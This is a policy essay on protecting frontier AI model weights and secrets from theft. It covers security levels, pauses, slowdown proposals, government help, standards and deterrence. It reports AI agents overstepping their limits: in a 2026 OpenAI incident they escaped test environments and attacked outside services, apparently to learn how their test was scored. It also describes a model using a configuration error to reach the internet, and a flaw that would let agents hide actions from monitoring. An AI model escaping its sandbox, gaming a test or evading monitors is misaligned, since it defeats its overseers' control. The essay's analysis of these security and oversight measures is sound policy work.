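The lab may also get less help from its own AI. If it doesn't trust its newest model to work freely inside the protected network, researchers have to use an older one or do more themselves. AI already seems to make progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. A lab with that speedup would lose about 40% of its pace if it stopped using AI for research. Restricting only the newest model should slow the lab less, but the loss will grow as models improve.

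Security restrictions are especially likely to hinder safety research, because much of the work that could help soon consists of testing the most capable model available. Researchers train it in different ways, try to get it to misbehave, and look for gaps in the systems that monitor it. This requires broad access to the model the lab most wants to protect. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal calculations, may need to export the kind of data that an output limit blocks. RAND notes that popular software for interpretability and debugging gives its users full access to the weights, so it fits none of the interfaces RAND recommends.

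A lab can reduce this harm by planning ahead. It could reserve places on the access list for safety researchers, let them do their analysis inside the isolated network, and build secure interpretability tools before it removes the existing ones. If it instead grants access based on what speeds up the next model, safety researchers will probably be among the first to lose access.

Protecting secrets may burden a lab even more than protecting weights, because it means restricting conversations, documents and travel. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues disagreed mainly about whether the secrets were worth the expense. Those who wanted strong security mostly accepted that it was expensive, and those who emphasised the expense mostly agreed that it was needed against sophisticated attackers. Experts with a background in cybersecurity were also more doubtful about soundproof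 or shielded rooms than those from intelligence services, who mostly considered them essential against states.

### What partial security buys

A lab has reason to accept these burdens even if a determined state could still steal the model, because partial security reduces the number of possible thieves. If a lab can defeat routine state operations, a leading state has to use one of its few top-priority operations to steal the model, and criminal groups and less capable states are unlikely to succeed. Partial security also reduces the number of attackers who could sabotage the lab's models.

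Slowing a theft down also helps. Suppose the lab has a 1% chance each day of noticing that someone is copying the weights. It would notice a two-day theft about 2% of the time and a 200-day theft about 87% of the time. The real figure for the longer theft could be much lower, because a thief who has found a way to hide from the monitoring might stay hidden for all 200 days. Even if the lab never noticed, the thief would end up with an older model. If the lab finished new models as often as Anthropic released versions of Claude Opus in early 2026, it would have nearly three newer ones by the end of the 200 days.

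This argument favours broad improvements over a single very strong defence. RAND points out that extra protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. An attacker blocked by a strict data limit may bribe a technician to steal a disk instead. A lab should therefore usually close the easiest route of attack before it perfects its best defence.

Partial security can also do harm if managers treat it as a reason to build a model they would otherwise have delayed. A lab that has gone from SL2 to SL3 is safer against criminals, but it still has to assume that a leading state could steal its best model.

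### Starting the slow work and checking the quick work

RAND advises labs moving up several levels quickly to start the slowest parts of SL4 and SL5 while they are still finishing SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest preparing secure facilities, staff vetting and checks on suppliers early, even if the lab isn't sure which level it will need.

Planning for SL5 can distract a lab from unfinished work at SL3. A lab's policy may limit access to 50 people while old permissions still work for 300. Under RAND's SL3 measures, permissions expire unless renewed, so an access list that only grows is a bad sign. A rule that depends on everyone remembering it is also a bad sign. RAND's example is the millions of emails meant for the US military that went to Mali because people typed .ml instead of .mil. So a lab that bans memory sticks should make its computers reject them.

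Staffing is another clue. For SL3, RAND expects a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the organisation's headcount, whichever is larger. A lab with 4,000 employees would need 200 security staff. If it has only 40, they may not have time to enforce its written rules.

The best way to check the defences is to try to steal the weights. RAND's SL3 includes test attacks by an elite, well-funded outside team that has the lab's code and an employee's login. SL4 adds regular manual and automated attempts to get the weights out. The testers should also switch off one layer of defence at a time, because RAND counts two layers as independent only if each still holds when the other has failed completely. Managers who don't know when testers last tried to steal the weights, or how far they got, can't tell whether the defences work.

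## Using delay and government help to cover the gap

If a lab's defences fail testing, its managers can hold back the model while they improve the defences, or ask a government for help. A lab that waits alone may lose its lead. A state can also vet staff and imitate a hostile intelligence service better than any company can.

### Which delays make theft harder

A lab can delay a model's release, its use inside the company, or its training. People call all three a "pause", but they affect a thief very differently.

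Delaying release does little to prevent theft, because the security gap starts when training ends, whether or not the model is on sale. Delay keeps the weights off the machines that serve customers and stops outsiders from training an imitation on the model's answers. But it also makes the model more attractive to steal, since outsiders can't rent anything as good.

Stopping internal use helps more if the lab also takes the weights offline. While a model is running, its weights have to be in the memory of many connected chips. Once nobody is using the model, the lab can encrypt one copy, store it on a disconnected disk, divide the key among several people and delete every other copy. A thief who hadn't already copied the weights would then need both the disk and the key. If the lab stops using the model but leaves the weights on its servers, they are about as easy to steal as before.

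Only a delay in training postpones the day when there is a new model to steal. Even then, a lab that stops partway through training has checkpoints to protect. These are partly trained versions of the model, which labs save regularly so that they can resume after a fault. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. A thief with enough chips could finish the training. And if the lab's researchers develop better methods during the pause, the lab will have more secrets to protect.

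### What the pauses of 2026 achieved

OpenAI paused twice in 2026, both times because its AI agents had escaped their test environments. In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test scored them. The incident also involved four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name.

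OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* that these measures did not halt all research.

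The second pause began in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The title of KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to different incidents. OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, after 11 days, and its most advanced models now train without internet access.

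The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, a small fraction of a security gap of six to 18 months, and they left the existing weights exposed to theft. Their main value was in the repairs OpenAI made. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, these weaknesses let agents leave their environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. An outside attacker who got a program running in the same environment could probably have used some of the same routes to send data out, so the repairs should help against theft too.

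OpenAI's new monitoring could also help. The company aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity. A fast connection could send out a lot of data in that hour, but if the lab also caps outgoing data at 1 GB a day, as in the earlier example, only about 42 MB can leave.

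OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and writes that the stricter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which reduces the risk that safety researchers lose access while other research continues.

Outsiders still can't tell how well the repairs worked. In October, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

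OpenAI's record shows that a leading lab will stop valuable work after a frightening incident. It is weaker evidence that a lab will stop because its defences against theft are unfinished. OpenAI knew what its agents had done, whereas a lab may never notice that someone has copied its weights.

Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026. That could speed up software repairs and access controls, but it won't get chips or buildings finished much sooner. Because the figure combines three kinds of work, we can't tell how many of the engineers protect model weights.

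In February, however, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It had a serious reason, since a lab that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But the old pledge would have applied when a dangerous model was ready before its defences were, which is the situation this gap creates. Anthropic's current promises to delay depend on what its rivals have and how well they protect it.

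### Would "an extra year or two" be enough?

To address this problem, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for an industry-wide slowdown, which he suggests could provide "an extra year or two". His September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes that outside evaluators work inside the labs, that companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first of these steps on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it.

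Whether a year or two is enough depends mostly on how much slow security work a lab has already done. The table uses OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated researcher as the date of automation and shows how many months earlier or later SL5 would be working.

| SL5 in operation | No slowdown | One extra year | Two extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028: the SL5 Task Force's target, already activated | 9 late | 3 early | 15 early |
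| Mid-2029: the same target, then activation | 15 late | 3 late | 9 early |
| March 2030: the same 39 months of work, started in December 2026 | 24 late | 12 late | Same time |
| End of 2031: five years of work, started in December 2026 | 45 late | 33 late | 21 late |

A two-year slowdown would be enough for a lab that follows the task force's plan, even if it starts only now, but not for a lab that has done none of the work if RAND's five-year estimate is right. A one-year slowdown is enough only for a lab that is already well prepared. In every case, the lab has to keep working on its defences during the slowdown, because the gap won't shrink in a year when nobody orders chips or builds secure sites.

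Slowing down by this much would be drastic. As of December 2026, OpenAI's target is 15 months away. To reach it a year late, the lab would have to spread 15 months of progress over 27, working at about 56% of its planned pace. A two-year delay would mean working at about 38%. The lab could also stop for a year or two and then continue at full speed, but the pauses of 2026 lasted only days or weeks.

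The extra time may also be shorter than it looks. If labs keep buying chips during the slowdown, they could progress faster when it ends. And if companies slow down only their releases while their internal models keep improving, they lose revenue without delaying the weights a thief most wants.

A voluntary slowdown also depends on the least secure lab near the frontier. If four labs wait for SL5 and a fifth continues at SL3, a state can steal the fifth lab's model. Evaluators inside the labs could make coordination more credible by checking whether each company is keeping to the agreed pace and whether its defences work. But more people would then have access to secrets, so the labs would have to vet the evaluators as carefully as their own staff.

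Amodei's proposal is therefore more useful for security than a longer wait before release, provided that it slows training and companies use the time to harden their systems. Nobody has shown that competing companies, let alone competing countries, would keep to it for two years.

### A national sprint

Governments can also shorten the gap by speeding up security work. In his IFP essay, Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI, security and technology, proposes a national sprint of two to three years. The White House would lead it and coordinate the defence, intelligence, energy and science agencies. Nevo thinks each part would be worth doing even without the overall programme.

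Attack testing could probably start soonest. Every three months, the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA would try to break into strategically important AI systems. They would use unpublished software flaws, physical break-ins and deception, and would sometimes start with an employee's login to imitate a disloyal insider. Companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. These tests would give labs much better evidence of how secure they are than commercial tests do, because commercial testers can't reproduce the methods of an advanced state.

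But the agencies might be reluctant to use their best methods. If they use an unpublished flaw in a test and the lab then fixes it, they may lose a way into foreign systems that run the same software. If they hold back such flaws, a lab could pass the test and still be vulnerable to a state that uses them. The testing would also need many scarce experts, since quarterly tests at five labs would mean 20 operations a year.

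The intelligence agencies would also report regularly on attempts to steal, modify or sabotage AI systems, and send emergency warnings. Key employees would get security clearances faster so that they could read the reports and warnings. An agency that watches a foreign government may discover a theft that a lab missed, and the lab could then start its emergency work months or years earlier.

Nevo wants two federal security agencies to design a staff screening process that balances security with fast hiring. Congress might have to change employment law, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules provide a precedent. Vetting alone wouldn't help a loyal employee whom a foreign service is blackmailing. Nevo also wants clear procedures for employees who receive threats, and suggests that people who could undermine a system on their own may eventually need special protection.

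The plan's most original proposal is for the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy to fund or build a set of small, highly secure pilot sites. The sites would run finished models but not train new ones from scratch. Engineers could use them to test parts of the SL5 design and train staff before anyone builds a full-scale facility, and government clients could run sensitive work there. In an emergency, the sites would also house a model that turns out, after training, to need stronger protection than its lab can give it.

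Such a shelter would be useful because labs often can't tell how capable a model is until they have used it. Suppose a lab discovers that its newest model can run research projects by itself, but the lab's defences are at SL3. Without a shelter, the lab would have to either lock the model away or keep using it and risk theft. With a shelter, it could move the weights to the secure site, delete the other copies and let researchers send the model tasks under strict limits. The lab would lose some speed and flexibility, but probably much less than if it stopped using the model.

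The shelter wouldn't help if a thief had copied the weights before the move. It would also need enough chips for the model, and someone would have to build it before the emergency. RAND's design for a secure site that runs finished models suggests that engineers could start with existing technology. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Nevo says RAND has given the US government and frontier labs recommendations for data centres that could withstand the most capable states, but turning those recommendations into a working site would still take a lot of work.

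If the sprint began in January 2027, it would end between the end of 2028 and the end of 2029, nine to 21 months after OpenAI's target for automated research. A one-year slowdown might be just long enough if the sprint ended in 2028. But the sprint would only give labs and agencies the option of SL5, and activating it would take more time. The full-scale secure data centres that follow the pilots would cost tens of billions of dollars and probably take longer.

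### Standards for secure data centres

Labs also need to know what security to build, and ordinary standards are a poor guide. The Foundation for American Innovation compared several widely used standards with the needs of data centres that train frontier models. In an ordinary data centre, operators can inspect much of the traffic as it crosses a boundary, but during training, enormous amounts of data move between chips inside the cluster, often with no suitable place to inspect them. Monitoring tools that work in an office network may not keep up.

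The foundation's stopgap is an overlay, a document that adapts an existing list of security controls to a special environment. An operator would start with the controls that NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends for high-impact systems. It would add protection for checkpoints and for the separate network that administrators use to control the machines, because an intruder on that network could take over much of the cluster. It would also prepare for incidents that ordinary plans don't cover, such as stolen weights or a sabotaged training run. Operators could start soon because an overlay needs no new standard, but it can't supply chips or inspection tools that don't exist.

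IAPS wants a standard specifically for AI security that starts with current best practice and later requires protection against sophisticated states. Governments could require it when they buy AI services or approve exports, and companies could use it to prove their security to insurers and customers. IAPS also recommends public funding for neglected defences, including two new programme managers for AI hardware and supply chains at DARPA, the US military's research agency. And it wants companies to report breaches and near misses. OpenAI did not notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was not connected to a foreign government.

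NIST has started on the standard. In July, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239), which responds to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Guo works in NIST's Computer Security Division, which IAPS suggests should develop the standard, and Tomlinson works at CAISI, one of several bodies that IAPS wants to collaborate on it. They analyse threats to the computing environment, including AI agents as possible insider threats, and give basic recommendations, such as checking every user and program continuously instead of trusting anything already inside the network.

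But the draft leaves out the site's perimeter, buildings, power and cooling, supply chain and staff, which a separate initiative is supposed to cover. Several of these are among the slowest to harden, so a lab that waits for complete federal guidance before ordering a secure building could lose years.

| Plan | What it would deliver | Timing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo's national sprint | Attack tests, intelligence, staff screening, pilot sites and the tools for SL5 | Two to three years | Proposal |
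| IAPS | A phased standard, research funding, incident reporting and safer supply chains | In phases | Proposal; NIST has begun groundwork for a standard |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Existing standards adapted to AI training | Near term, until a dedicated standard exists | Proposal; NIST already uses overlays in other AI guidance |
| NIST's SP 800-239 | Threat analysis and basic recommendations for the computing environment | Draft in July 2026, comments until 25 September | Voluntary draft |

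The groups are at least talking to each other. NIST's (2026) programme for a July workshop includes talks on the SL5 Task Force's standard, a RAND standard for SL3 and CAISI's framework for data-centre security. If these groups agree on common requirements, a lab could buy equipment for SL3 now without replacing it later.

A voluntary standard can also become a requirement in practice. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the government already requires contractors to follow some earlier NIST publications. Federal contracts could also require compliance with the finished version of SP 800-239. This would give the government strong leverage over labs that want its business, but a contract for a chatbot may not cover the separate cluster where a lab keeps its best research model.

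*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets out a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their cyber capabilities, and the order rules out using the scheme to create mandatory licensing. It also creates a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, which could help labs indirectly. The order states a policy of protecting American intellectual property from theft, but it contains no programme for hardening AI labs.

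The 30-day period is also poorly suited to the theft problem. It comes before a release to partners, so a lab that uses a research model only internally for six months may have no reason to offer access during that time. And a model could be excellent at AI research without being the kind of cyber threat the order is designed to identify.

### Making security pay

Even with a good standard, a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind one that doesn't. The Institute for Progress proposes a trade in the final part of its series *Compute in America*. The government would create "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of at least five gigawatts, help finance their power plants and speed up permits. In return, the companies would have to invest in protection against attacks by states.

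The offer is attractive because power is among the things AI companies need most. It would also reach new data centres while engineers can still change the designs. But faster construction gives labs more computing power, which could bring automated research forward. If a zone opens a year early and its security is a year late, the bargain widens the gap. The government would do better to supply power in stages, as the site passes each security test, than to accept a promise to finish the defences later.

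### Can deterrence cover the gap?

A state might also leave a model alone because it fears the consequences. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state tries to gain decisive power through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, possibly with physical attacks on data centres. Each side therefore has reason not to race for dominance. The paper's strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive.

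In principle, this could protect the world during a security gap without waiting for new buildings. A state that stole a research model and used it for a sudden attempt at dominance would risk losing its data centres. But it could keep the theft secret and use the model more quietly. Its rivals would then have to notice the resulting research, which may look much like other work in a large data centre.

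They would also have to agree on when to act. Labs already struggle to say when AI has made their own research "substantially" faster, and a foreign government would have much less information. A government that acts too early would be attacking a country over ordinary research, but if it waits for proof, the sabotage may come too late, especially when copies of the model are already in several places. A physical attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war, so a threat to attack them may not be believable.

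Deterrence of this kind also conflicts with SL5. Defences that stop a foreign service from stealing a model make it harder for that service to monitor or sabotage the lab's work. A rival that expects to lose this ability might attack before the defences are complete, or consider a missile strike once cyberattacks no longer work. Agreed inspections could reduce this danger, if governments can design them to avoid exposing weights or secrets.

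Threatening to punish the theft itself is less dramatic and easier to justify. A government can prosecute spies, impose sanctions or expel diplomats, but only if someone discovers the theft and identifies the thief. Even then, a model that automates AI research may be valuable enough to the thief to outweigh any of these penalties. Deterrence can add to a lab's defences, but it is a poor reason to delay building them.

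### The price of state help

The more the government helps, the more power it gains over the AI labs. Under Nevo's plan, the government would own the full-scale secure data centres, and public-private partnerships would run them much like the Department of Energy's national laboratories. If those were the only places where companies could safely run their best models, officials could favour one company, demand access for the military or shut out a critic. The agencies that test the AI labs' security would also learn how to break into them.

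Putting several companies' models in one place would also mean that one successful attack could expose them all. A shared site may be much better protected than any of the labs, but IAPS warns that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems.

Openness would suffer too. Companies can't publish the details of classified attack tests, and outside researchers may find it harder to check safety claims. Strict vetting could exclude foreign scientists many labs depend on. A government can reduce the damage by letting cleared evaluators from outside the executive branch see the results and publishing at least whether each lab passed.

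Research would also slow down, as it did at OpenAI. If every frontier lab accepts the same restrictions, the slowdown is partly helpful because it leaves more time for security work that can't be done quickly. If only American labs accept them, their lead over foreign labs will shrink but be harder to steal. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely theft was without the restrictions and how much of the lead it would have erased.

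These drawbacks vary a lot between measures. Attack tests, warnings and help with vetting leave companies in control of their models, and a later government can end this help without closing a data centre. A small pilot site gives the state more control, but a lab could limit its use to models that the lab's own defences can't protect. It makes sense to start with these measures and to decide who would control the large government-owned sites before anyone has to move a model into one in a hurry.
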